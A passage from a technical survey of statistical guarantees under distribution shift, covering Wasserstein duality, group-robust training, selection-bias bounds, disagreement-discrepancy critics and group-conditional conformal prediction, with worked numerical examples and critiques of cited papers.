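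The main tool for computing Wasserstein bounds is a duality theorem, which Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use to audit fairness. Let $d(z,z')$ be the distance between two cases and $\ell(z)$ the loss on case $z$. For a radius $\delta$,

$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ =\ \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\lambda\delta+\mathbb E_P\Bigl[\sup_{z'}\bigl(\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

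The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each source case $z$, the inner maximisation is over points $z'$, and the quantity maximised is the loss at $z'$ minus the penalty for moving there from $z$. Every nonnegative $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, because the average loss after any permitted move equals the average of loss minus penalty, plus the average penalty. The first term can't exceed the average of the inner maxima, and the second is at most $\lambda\delta$. By the theorem, the smallest of these bounds is sharp.

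Suppose the model gets 30% of group C wrong. Another 10% are right but only 0.1 from an input that the model would get wrong, and the remaining 60% are right and at distance 1 from such an input. With a radius of 0.02 inside the group, moving the near cases first creates the most errors. Moving all of them uses 0.01 of the radius, and the other 0.01 is enough to move 1% of the group a distance of 1. The worst-case error rate is therefore 0.41. In the dual formula, a multiplier of 1 gives 0.41, while multipliers of 5 and 10 give the valid but looser bounds 0.45 and 0.50.

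The radius has no meaning until the analyst defines the distance between inputs. In a table of patients, the analyst must decide how many years of age count as much as one unit of blood pressure. For images, the distance between raw pixels is easy to compute, but it can be large when an object moves slightly and small when a small patch hides a tumour.

If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then with $\lambda=L$, moving a data point never raises its loss by more than $\lambda$ times the distance moved, so the bound is $R(P)+L\delta$. The smallest such $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss.

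No finite $L$ exists for 0-1 loss, because it jumps at the boundary between two predictions. The increase in error then depends mostly on how many cases lie close to the boundary. If a group's correctly classified cases are spread evenly near it, with 1% of the group in every 0.01 of distance, moving all those within 0.1 across it takes a radius of only 0.005 and adds ten percentage points to the error rate. Quartering the radius only halves this increase. Ehyaei and colleagues prove the corresponding result for fairness gaps, which grow like $\sqrt\delta$ when cases lie right up to the boundary, but only in proportion to $\delta$ when an empty strip separates the cases from it.

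### Keeping groups and labels fixed

Ehyaei and colleagues give infinite distance to any move that would change a case's group or label. A population with different shares is then infinitely far away. Their Proposition 3 describes the populations that remain. The share $p_k$ of every combination $k$ of group and label stays the same, and the within-group shifts satisfy

$$\sum_k p_k\,W(Q_k,P_k)\ \le\ \delta .$$

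The groups thus divide a common budget, and small groups can shift further. With $\delta=0.01$ and the running example's shares, group A alone could shift by 0.014 and group C alone by 0.20. If group C has the distances given above, its error rate could rise from 0.30 to 0.59, but the population's average would rise by only 0.0145. The common budget does not account for changes in the shares, so an analyst who expects group C to become more common should set a separate radius for each group, compute each $W_k$ and then apply the share-shift bound.

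The unequal distances matter for fairness because fairness measures compare groups regardless of size. Suppose a lender's applicants are 80% from one group and 20% from another, and the relevant applicants lie 0.1 from the boundary between acceptance and rejection. A budget of 0.002 can change the decision for 10% of the smaller group but only 2.5% of the larger one.

To find the largest possible gap in acceptance rates, Ehyaei and colleagues first compute each applicant's distance to the decision boundary. The gap widens when a rejected applicant in the first group or an accepted applicant in the second crosses the boundary. The algorithm starts with the moves that widen the gap most per unit of budget and continues until the budget runs out. Sorting is the slowest part of choosing the moves, but computing the distances can take much longer for a neural network.

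The researchers measured fairness on eight datasets, including data on income, credit, medical spending and law students. They recomputed the usual measures 10,000 times on random samples of 1,000 cases, and the results varied widely even when the model stayed the same. They then trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of that size from a dataset of home-equity credit applications and computed the worst-case gap with a radius of 0.01. This worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset, as an upper bound should be.

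This is evidence that the radius can compensate for sampling error, but not strong evidence about distribution shift, because the samples and the full dataset come from the same population. The paper's main finite-sample theorem has the same limitation, since it guarantees only that the worst case computed from the sample is at least the true value in the source. The theorem also requires more than $\alpha^2/\delta^2$ cases. With 1,000 cases and $\delta=0.01$, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.32, but the formula for $\alpha$ multiplies a measure of the model class's complexity by at least 96, so the theorem almost certainly doesn't cover the experiment.

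To cover a shift as well, the analyst can add a margin to the radius for the distance between the sample and the source. With more than a few features, this margin shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. According to a further result in the paper, it is of order $n^{-1/d}$ for $d$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it with ten features takes about a thousand times as many cases.

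### Training for both kinds of change

Two training methods extend group DRO by adding a Wasserstein set around each group. Jo and colleagues let the group shares change freely and let every case move within a radius of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in its group. With 7,000 cases in group A and 500 in group C, the radius for C would be 3.7 times the radius for A. Because the radius shrinks as the sample grows, it suits sampling error better than a real change of hospital or camera.

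They measure distance between the features in the network's last hidden layer instead of between raw images. They can then search for the worst features within a ball, which is much easier than searching for the worst image. Some features in that ball may not correspond to any image, so the objective is an upper bound on the true worst case. They expect the gap between the two to be small but don't prove it.

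A radius in feature space also can't be compared across networks. If one network's features are ten times as large as another's and its final layer's weights are a tenth as large, the two make identical predictions, but a shift of the same radius can change the first network's outputs only a tenth as much.

Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the rarest group between training and testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

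| Change in the rarest group | Group DRO, no change | Hierarchical sets, no change | Group DRO, after the change | Hierarchical sets, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits: rotated by 90° | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds: ducks and other waterfowl replaced by seabirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA: blond men without glasses replaced by blond men with glasses | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

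The CelebA result is the most convincing. Group DRO lost almost 30 percentage points when the men wore glasses, and the new method recovered about 12 of them. On the digits, group DRO's results varied by about 8 points between runs, more than the difference between the methods. Accuracy on Waterbirds seems to improve after the change because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, both methods did slightly better without the change than with it.

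*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also places a Wasserstein set around each group, but measures distance between the cases themselves. For neural networks, it replaces the radius with a penalty $\gamma$ per unit of distance, which stays constant throughout training. This is the dual formula with $\lambda=\gamma$. The method uses gradient steps to search for the worst place to move each case.

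The task was to predict whether people in a US census dataset earn more than $50,000. Each of the six groups combined one of three race categories with one of the two income labels. Education levels were equally common in the training data but had their natural frequencies in the test data.

| Average over ten runs | Ordinary training | One Wasserstein set, no groups | Group DRO | One Wasserstein set per group |
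|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six group accuracies | 54.7% | 51.7% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 8.2% | 2.9% | 56.1% | 61.3% |

Using the groups made far more difference than adding the Wasserstein sets. A Wasserstein set without groups did worse than ordinary training, probably because large groups still dominated the average. The new method improved on group DRO by about five points in the worst group, with standard deviations of four to six points across runs. The improvement was larger when the researchers varied the proportion of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, with a worst-group accuracy of 60% to 63% for the new method and 40% to 45% for group DRO.

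The best penalty was only 0.0001, so moving a case was hardly penalized. The search took 100 steps of size 0.05, and this limit probably determined how far the cases moved more than the penalty did. That could also help explain why raising the penalty hardly changed the results.

Neither method produces a valid bound for the trained network. Both use gradient steps to search for the worst move, and they can stop before finding the true maximum. The computed loss may therefore be too low, which is acceptable during training but not for a guarantee.

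### Guarantees for neural networks

A guarantee needs an upper limit on how much the loss can rise when a case moves. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, obtain one from the network's weights. If the network's output changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of input distance, and the loss by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of output, their bound is

$$R(Q)\ \le\ R(P)+\delta\,L_\ell L_f .$$

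An analyst can get a valid $L_f$ quickly by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances. The usual activation functions between layers don't increase distances, so they don't affect the product. The product is often far larger than the true constant, because the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up. If each of five layers can stretch distances by a factor of 3, the product is 243, and with $L_\ell=1$ a radius of 0.001 adds 0.243 to the bound. Computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard for common networks, as Weber and colleagues note, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

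The theorem in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* also needs a correction. It assumes covariate shift, but the proof does not account for label probabilities that vary with the input. For example, a model might always output 0, for "healthy", with the patient's probability of being ill as its input. If that probability is 0.20 for every source patient and 0.30 for every target patient, the error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Since the model's output never changes, $L_f=0$ and the theorem's bound is 0.20, which is below the target error rate.

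There are two ways to repair the inequality. With two labels and a loss between 0 and 1, the analyst can add $\delta L_\eta$, where $L_\eta$ limits how fast the probability of a label changes with the input. This requires knowledge of the population, because the network's weights contain no information about $L_\eta$. Alternatively, the analyst can use an uncertainty set in which inputs move but every case keeps its label, as in the fairness audits. The original inequality is correct for that set, but it then covers a change of scanner for the same patients and not the arrival of different patients.

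To bound an error rate, the analyst has to replace the 0-1 loss with a smooth loss that is never smaller than it. One choice equals 1 for every wrong answer and falls gradually to 0 as the model becomes more confident in a right one. A more gradual fall gives a smaller $L_\ell$ but a higher loss on the source, because more right answers receive a nonzero loss.

A single constant also exaggerates the effect of larger radii. Each value of $\lambda$ in the dual formula gives a bound that is a straight line in $\delta$. The lowest of these lines at each radius forms a concave curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. In the example with group C, $\lambda = 10$ gives the line $0.30+10\delta$ and $\lambda = 1$ gives $0.39+\delta$. The first line is lower up to a radius of 0.01, and the second is lower beyond it. At a radius of 0.05, the first line alone would give a bound of 0.80,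 while the concave certificate gives 0.44.

Computing such a curve for a network requires an upper limit on the inner maximum for every held-out case. Gokavarapu and colleagues describe verification software that computes such limits. *Complete* verifiers find the exact maximum, but their running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. *Incomplete* verifiers replace the network with a simpler mathematical description that includes every output the network can produce and some it can't. They can handle larger networks, and their limits are never too low, though they may be too high to be useful. Unlike the gradient searches used in training, either kind of verifier gives a valid bound once the analyst adds a margin for sampling error.

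## Using partial data from the target population

The bounds so far use no data from the target, so they have to cover every population within the chosen limits. Analysts often have some target data, such as a census table, averages from a health registry, or scans without diagnoses. These data rule out some targets in the uncertainty set, which can lower the bound.

### Known group shares

If the distribution of cases within each group is the same in the source and the target, an analyst who knows the target's group shares can estimate its error rate by *reweighting*, which gives every source case in group $k$ the weight $q_k/p_k$. The table shows this calculation for the earlier sample of 10,000 held-out cases, with target shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

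| Group | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 0.857 | 240 |
| B | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| C | 150 | 3 | 450 |

The weighted errors add up to 940, so the target error rate is 0.094, or 0.107 with the exact confidence limits. Survey statisticians call this calculation post-stratification.

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The usual measure of this effect is the *design effect*, $n\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$. Here it is 1.214, which is one plus the chi-squared distance of 0.214 between the source and target shares. The 10,000 cases therefore give about the same precision as 8,200 equally weighted ones, if the loss is equally variable in every group. But group C has both the largest weight and the most variable loss, so the variance of the estimated error rate more than doubles.

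Knowing only some of the group shares still narrows the range of possible error rates. If a census gives only group C's share, 0.15, the other 0.85 can be any mixture of A and B, and the error rate lies between 0.079 and 0.130. An analyst who knows all the shares but doubts that the mix of cases within each group is stable can assume a limit on how much it changes. If no kind of case can become more than 1.5 times as common within its group, the error rate is at most 1.5 × 0.094 = 0.141.

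The source is often a selected part of the target, such as the patients of one hospital within a country. If the analyst knows each kind of person's probability of entering the source, and none of these probabilities is zero, weighting each person by the inverse of their probability recovers the target. Without those probabilities, the source data can be consistent with different targets. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same source scores are consistent with a population where 90% of people score below 0.9 and one where 81.9% do.

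### When only some causes of selection are known

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derive a bound for the case in between. The analyst knows some of the variables that drive selection, $U$, and has their joint distribution in the target. The source data also contain the remaining selection variables, $U^*$, but for the target the analyst has only their means and variances. The bound requires three assumptions:

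- *Conditional independence*: among people with the same $U$ and $U^*$, entering the source is unrelated to the model's inputs $X$ and the outcome $Y$.
- *Common support*: every combination of values that occurs in the target can also occur in the source.
- The loss is never negative.

With $p$ for source and $q$ for target probabilities, the bound is

$$R(Q)\ \le\ \mathbb E_P\bigl[w\,\phi\cdot\text{loss}\bigr],\qquad w=\frac{q(U)}{p(U)},\qquad \phi=\frac{\max_{u^*}\,p(X,Y\mid U,u^*)}{p(X,Y\mid U)} .$$

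The weight $w$ corrects the mix of known variables, as in post-stratification, and $\phi$ allows for the unknown ones. Conditional independence means that $p(X,Y\mid U,u^*)$ is the same in both populations. The target's frequency of a given $X$ and $Y$ among people with the same $U$ is therefore an average of $p(X,Y\mid U,u^*)$ over $u^*$, so it can't exceed the largest of the values being averaged.

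Suppose a model predicts illness from a test result. Age and insurance affect who comes to the hospital, but the analyst knows only about age. Old people make up 20% of the source population and 40% of the target population, and 90% of each age band in the source have insurance. The table gives the model's error rate for each group, counting both missed illnesses and false alarms.

| | Insured: missed | Insured: false alarm | Uninsured: missed | Uninsured: false alarm |
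|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Old | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

For an old patient whose illness the model misses, $w$ is 0.40/0.20 = 2. Such misses affect 3% of all old patients in the source but 12% of the uninsured ones, so $\phi=4$ and the case counts eight times. Adding up all the errors gives a bound of 0.148, while reweighting by age alone gives 0.088. If half of each age band in the target has no insurance, the true error rate is 0.102, which is above the reweighted estimate but within the bound.

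The bound isn't sharp, because it takes the maximum separately for each combination of input and outcome. It thus combines the missed illnesses of the uninsured with the false alarms of the insured, and no population has both. The analyst can avoid this by averaging the loss first:

$$R(Q)\ \le\ \sum_u q(u)\,\max_{u^*}\,\mathbb E_P[\text{loss}\mid u,u^*] .$$

This version needs the same assumptions, is never higher, and gives 0.120 in the example. It requires only an error rate for each combination of selection variables, not the frequency of every input and outcome.

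Variable means from the target population can lower the bound further. Liu and colleagues use these means to find the unknown selection variables, but not to calculate the bound. If a registry shows that half of the target population has no insurance, then in the worst case this half includes all the old people, and the error rate is 0.110.

### Searching for the other selection variables

The search covers recorded variables other than the model's inputs and the outcome. Liu and colleagues model the probability of selection with one coefficient per variable and weight each source case by the inverse of that probability. They choose the coefficients so that the weighted source averages match the target averages. They repeat this on 1,000 resamples of the data and keep each variable whose coefficient has a 99.5% interval that excludes zero.

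In tests with known selection variables, the search did better than picking variables at random or by correlation. Its F2 score, which penalises missed variables more than false ones, was 0.84 on synthetic data and 0.81 on health records, where 1 is perfect. The search uses such wide intervals to avoid nominating variables wrongly. For an upper bound, however, missing a variable is worse. With known frequencies, an unnecessary variable can only raise the maximum, while a missing one can make the bound invalid.

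A search cannot find a cause of selection that nobody recorded. The outcome itself can also affect selection. If people come to the hospital because they have the disease the model predicts, conditional independence fails.

### Results on health records

Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US research programme that links surveys to medical records. They treated the participants as the target and simulated selection into a source, using variables such as income, insurance and housing. The models predicted diagnoses such as diabetes and heart disease. They measured performance by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true outcome. In the table, a "nonlinear" rule also uses squares and products of the selection variables.

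| Data and selection rule | Valid bounds | Valid results, best reweighting method | 95th percentile of bound minus true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us, nonlinear | 97% | 82% | 0.17 |
| All of Us, linear | 91% | 80% | 0.07 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 90% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Synthetic, linear | 89% | 63% | 0.14 |

The comparison somewhat favors the bound. Reweighting estimates the true loss, and even a good estimate will be too low about half the time. The researchers also counted a result as valid if it was only slightly too low. In a further test on political survey data, plain reweighting was about 0.01 too low on average, yet it counted as valid in every run. An excess of 0.17 is also large, given that selection raised the log loss by as little as 0.03 in some tasks.

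A second experiment used real selection, with MIMIC-IV, a set of records from one US hospital, as the source and All of Us as the target. For models that predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the true target loss, while the reweighting methods were much further off. These results are encouraging but cover only two tasks. A third model predicted death within eight hours, an outcome that the target data lack, so nobody can check its bound. The researchers cite earlier studies in which mortality models from single hospitals did poorly elsewhere, which makes the predicted increase in loss plausible.

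### Why an estimated bound can be too low

When the true target loss is available, Liu and colleagues divide the gap between the bound and that loss into three parts. The first is the slack from taking a maximum, which is never negative. The second comes from violations of conditional independence and the third from a lack of common support. The last two can be negative, and if they outweigh the slack, the bound falls below the true loss.

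In small samples, the third part could be large and negative because some combinations of values in the target never appeared in the source sample, so their losses were missing from the average. Strong selection, unbalanced variables and more inputs also increased the violations. Continuous variables caused further problems because the method has to estimate densities. When the selection variables followed a normal distribution, a few enormous density estimates distorted the result, and the bound tended to fall short by as much as the simpler methods did.

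The method doesn't add a margin for sampling error either. With 0-1 loss and few selection variables, an analyst can use the version that averages the loss first and replace each error rate with its upper confidence limit. A combination with no source cases then gets an error rate of 1 instead of being left out of the calculation.

Since the three parts require the true loss, the researchers offer three diagnostics for ordinary use:

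- **A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares the estimated selection probabilities, based on the known variables, in the source and the target. A large difference may mean that the populations overlap too little.
- **The design effect** of the weights from the search shows whether a few cases dominate. A cautious user might require it to be well below 10.
- **Propensity invariance** checks conditional independence. The analyst divides the source by estimated selection probability, trains classifiers in one part to predict other variables from the selection variables, and tests them in the other parts. Large differences in performance suggest a violation.

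On synthetic data, the design effect was the most informative of the three. It averaged between 50 and 69 with 1,000 target cases and below 4 with a much larger sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic hardly changed, averaging between 0.14 and 0.19. It measures whether two distributions differ, not whether one covers the other, so it can be large when the only problem is the shift that the bound already corrects. The third diagnostic uses only people who entered the source, and they may differ from people who didn't in ways that comparing them with each other cannot reveal.

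### Training a critic on unlabelled inputs

Sometimes the analyst has no list of selection variables but does have inputs from the target, such as scans without diagnoses. Rosenfeld and Garg use these to compute the bound whose reliability came up earlier. For two classifiers $h$ and $h'$, the *disagreement discrepancy* is how much more often they give different answers on the target than on the source:

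$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr_Q[h\ne h']-\Pr_P[h\ne h'] .$$

Suppose that one rule, $y^*$, gives the correct label for every input in both populations. A model's error rate is then its rate of disagreement with $y^*$, so $R(Q)=R(P)+\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $y^*$ on the target, so the method trains a second classifier, the *critic* $h'$, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. The condition for the bound is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. If so, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

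$$R(Q)\ \le\ \hat R(P)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}} ,$$

where the hats mark values measured on $n_P$ held-out source cases and $n_Q$ target cases.

In the running example, group C's share grows from 0.05 to 0.15, and A's share falls by the same amount. A critic that contradicts the model on every case in C and agrees with it elsewhere has a discrepancy of 0.10. No critic can have a larger one, because the maximum is the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, which is also 0.10. The bound is 0.168 before the sampling margin, compared with 0.094 from reweighting. With 10,000 cases from each population and $\delta=0.01$, the margin adds 0.034.

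If any critic were allowed, the best one would always satisfy the condition. But two sets of images may have no image in common, which makes the total variation distance 1 and the bound vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, which use either the network's learned features or its final scores for each class, the *logits*. With this restriction the condition can fail, so it has to be assumed. The argument for assuming it is that nobody chose the true labels to make this classifier fail, so some simple critic should be able to do at least as much damage as those labels do.

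The table summarises tests on 11 image datasets with $\delta=0.01$. *Domain-adversarial* training penalises features that distinguish the source from the target, which removes the differences a critic needs.

| Method | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, domain-adversarial training | Average distance from true accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier estimators | 12–30% | 2–18% | 0.07–0.11 |
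| Critic using logits | 98.9% | 75% | 0.15 |
| Critic using features | 100% | 100% | 0.28 |
| Critic using logits, no sampling margin | 76% | 42% | 0.08 |

The last row shows that a good part of the bound's reliability comes from the sampling margin. Larger samples would shrink the margin, and the bound would then depend more on the condition. Target labels can confirm the condition afterwards. Among ordinary models tested on at least 500 target cases, the researchers confirmed it with near certainty for 56% of shifts when the critic used features and 26% when it used logits. Results for the other shifts were inconclusive.

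### Changed labels and overlapping inputs

If the correct labels change between the populations, the bound must also include the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the chosen class can achieve. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that this term is unavoidable in the worst case and that estimating it generally requires target labels. The paper tightens the rest of the bound by comparing the critic with the source labels instead of with the model's answers on the source. With an unrestricted critic, this lowers the bound in the running example from 0.168 to 0.164.

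Inputs common in both populations cause a different problem, because training pushes the critic to agree and disagree with the model on the same kind of case. Mishra and Liu use a classifier to tell source from target inputs, and give less weight to disagreement on target cases that look like source cases. Their bounds were tighter on several real datasets and remained reliable. But they assume that the model's error rate in the region of overlap is no higher in the target than in the source. A share shift can break this assumption. In the running example, all three groups occur in both populations, so everyone is in the overlap, and the error rate there rises from 0.068 to 0.094. Ignoring disagreement in the whole overlap would give a bound of 0.068 before the sampling margin.

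### A flaw in how critics learn to disagree

The number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's parameters, so training minimises a smooth substitute, a *surrogate loss*. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the existing surrogates are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Minimising them can fail to produce the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, and the resulting bound can be too low.

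The ideal critic disagrees with the model wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source. Suppose there are ten classes and an input is 0.8 times as common in the source as in the target. Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate, in the form that Marchant and colleagues analyse, is lowest when the critic gives the model's class a probability of about 18% and each of the other nine about 9%. The model's class still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees when it should disagree.

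The proposed repair replaces the disagreement part of the surrogate with $-\log(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's class. This loss no longer favours an even spread over the other classes. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that it is consistent for any number of classes, but one step assumes that whenever the critic agrees with the model, $s$ is above one half. That is certain only with two classes. In the example, the new loss is lowest at $s=0.44$, regardless of how the critic divides the remaining 0.56. If the critic divides it evenly, each other class gets about 0.06, and the critic still agrees with the model.

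The new loss therefore permits the ideal critic but doesn't guarantee it. To fix this, the critic's answer should be its most probable class other than the model's whenever $s$ is below one half.

The new loss still worked better in practice. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models, and the number of invalid bounds for domain-adversarial models fell from 13 to 6. With either loss, the bounds failed more often than the stated $\delta$ when $\delta$ was small. Marchant and colleagues also slightly altered up to half of the target images to make the bound fail. The more images they altered, the more the bound underestimated the true error, though the new loss produced the fewest failures.

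## Guaranteeing prediction sets for known and new groups

So far the model's answers were fixed, and the task was to bound how often they are wrong. An analyst can also choose an acceptable error rate and make the answers less precise until they meet it. A *prediction set* is a set of possible answers, such as three diagnoses or a range of 4 to 9 days. Its *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true answer. A set that misses the true answer counts as an error, so 90% coverage means an error rate of 0.10. A set containing every possible answer has perfect coverage but is useless, so the size of the sets matters as much as their coverage.

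### How conformal prediction works

*Conformal prediction* builds prediction sets for any fixed model. The most common version needs held-out labelled cases, called calibration cases, and a chosen miss rate $\alpha$.

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for input $x$ badly. For numbers, this can be the distance between $y$ and the prediction. For labels, it can be 1 minus the model's probability for $y$.
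2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the $n$ calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores and take number $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ from the bottom, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at most the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.10$, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new case comes from the same population, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The set contains the true answer if that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the score needed in step 3 doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer.

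The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. After a share shift, the $n+1$ cases are no longer exchangeable, because the new case is more likely than a calibration case to come from a group that has grown.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and the patients belong to groups A, B and C with the usual source shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The model's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 5 days in group A, 0 to 10 in B and 0 to 14 in C. With a large calibration sample, the threshold is 7 days, so each interval extends 7 days on either side of the prediction. These intervals miss no stays in A, 30% in B and 50% in C, or 10% overall. If the shares become 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the intervals miss 15% of stays.

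### Three ways to calibrate for known groups

The next table compares three remedies in this example.

| Calibration | Margins for A, B, C (days) | Coverage in A, B, C | Coverage in the target | Average margin in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the source as a whole | 7, 7, 7 | 100%, 70%, 50% | 85% | 7.0 |
| To the hardest group | 12.6, 12.6, 12.6 | 100%, 100%, 90% | 98.5% | 12.6 |
| Separately in each group | 4.5, 9, 12.6 | 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 6.8 |
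| Weighted by the target shares | 8.4, 8.4, 8.4 | 100%, 84%, 60% | 90% | 8.4 |

Calibrating to the hardest group is valid for any mixture of the groups, by the same averaging argument as for the worst-group loss, and doesn't require knowing each patient's group. But it makes group A's margin almost three times as wide as necessary. Separate calibration gives the narrowest intervals on average, but it requires each patient's group at the time of prediction. Weighting requires only the target shares, but its guarantee applies only to the target as a whole, so the intervals still miss 40% of stays in group C.

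Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, reduce the cost of protecting every group. They build a set for each group and take the union, which covers the true answer with the required probability in every mixture. The union can be large if similar patients stay 3 days at one hospital and 9 at another. To keep it small, they work out the best possible set for a given input. If $f_k(y\mid x)$ is the density of answer $y$ in group $k$, the smallest set with the required coverage in every group consists of the answers for which

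$$\sum_k\lambda_k(x)\,f_k(y\mid x)>1,$$

apart from ties. The weight $\lambda_k(x)$ is positive only for groups whose coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$, so groups that are easy to cover don't affect the set. The method estimates this sum and uses its negative as the score for all groups. A poor estimate makes the sets larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. On satellite images and medical data, the sets were much smaller than simple unions.

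When the target shares are unknown, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a second classifier to estimate the probability $\hat\lambda_k$ that a case belongs to group $k$. If $m_k(t)$ of the $n_k$ calibration scores in group $k$ are at most $t$, the threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\sum_k\hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(t)}{n_k+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

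One version uses each case's own probabilities, and the other averages the probabilities over a batch of target cases. The researchers tested both on ImageNet photographs in 26 groups, using 100 random target mixtures in which a few groups usually dominated. The required coverage was 90%.

| Calibration | Mean coverage | Standard deviation across mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 2.6 points |
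| Weighted for each case | 91.0% | 0.9 points |
| Weighted for the batch | 91.2% | 0.6 points |
| Weighted with the true shares | 91.2% | 0.6 points |

Ordinary calibration gave the right coverage on average but was unreliable for individual mixtures, and weighting removed most of the variation between mixtures. In a similar test, calibrating to the hardest group gave coverage far above the required 95%.

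The theorem for the case-by-case version is too strong, however. Its proof treats a new case as exchangeable with each group's calibration cases, even though the threshold depends on the new case's own input. Suppose two groups are equally common, and 30% of the first and 70% of the second have ambiguous inputs. True answers in the first group score 10 for ambiguous inputs and 1 for the others, while all true answers in the second group score 0. An ambiguous case has a 30% chance of being in the first group, so a threshold of 1 seems to give coverage of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 = 91%. But this threshold misses every ambiguous case in the first group, so the true overall coverage is 85%, even though the group probabilities are exactly right.

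The batch version doesn't have this problem, but it requires the average of the estimated probabilities to match the target shares. A classifier trained on the source will tend to underestimate the share of a group that has grown, unless the input almost always reveals the group. Photographs of different kinds of object do reveal it, which helps explain the good results.

In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) also measured the size of the sets. The table shows their results on synthetic patient data with six possible diagnoses and four grouping attributes, including age and region. The required coverage was again 90%.

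| Calibration | Overall coverage | Average number of diagnoses in the set | Average distance of group coverage from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 89.5% | 2.31 | 14.5 points |
| By one attribute at a time, then the union | 94.5% | 2.42 | 6.2 points |
| By every combination of attributes | 95.9% | 3.34 | 6.0 points |
| With learned groups | 90.1% | 2.23 | 4.2 points |

The last column also counts excess coverage as an error, which probably explains most of the 6.0 points for calibration by every combination. With distinct scores, separate calibration exceeds the required coverage by at most $1/(n+1)$ in a group with $n$ calibration cases. An overall excess of almost six points therefore suggests that some groups had 16 cases or fewer. The learned method pools calibration data from patients with similar score patterns and had the smallest prediction sets. But its guarantee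 holds only for the population as a whole, so a shift in group shares can invalidate it.

### Overlapping and fractional groups

Separate calibration assumes that each case belongs to only one group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) removes this restriction by giving each group $G$ a number $\beta_G$. The threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for all its groups, so the threshold for a 70-year-old woman is the number for women plus the number for people over 65. Group membership can also depend on the label, so candidate labels for the same input can have different thresholds.

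The method chooses the numbers $\beta_G$ by minimising the *pinball loss* on the calibration cases. For a score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$, this loss is $(1-\alpha)(s-\theta)$ if $s\ge\theta$ and $\alpha(\theta-s)$ otherwise. A small increase in $\beta_G$ lowers the loss by $1-\alpha$ per unit for every case in $G$ whose score is above its threshold and raises it by $\alpha$ per unit for every case whose score is below. At the minimum these effects balance, so a fraction $\alpha$ of the calibration cases in $G$ have scores above their thresholds, apart from the few exactly on them. This holds for all the groups at once, even if they overlap. If they don't overlap, the method reduces to calibrating each group separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

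Fractional membership is useful when a group attribute is missing at prediction time. The method then replaces 0-or-1 membership with the probability that the case belongs to the group given its input and label. The guarantee assumes these probabilities are known exactly, but in practice another model estimates them.

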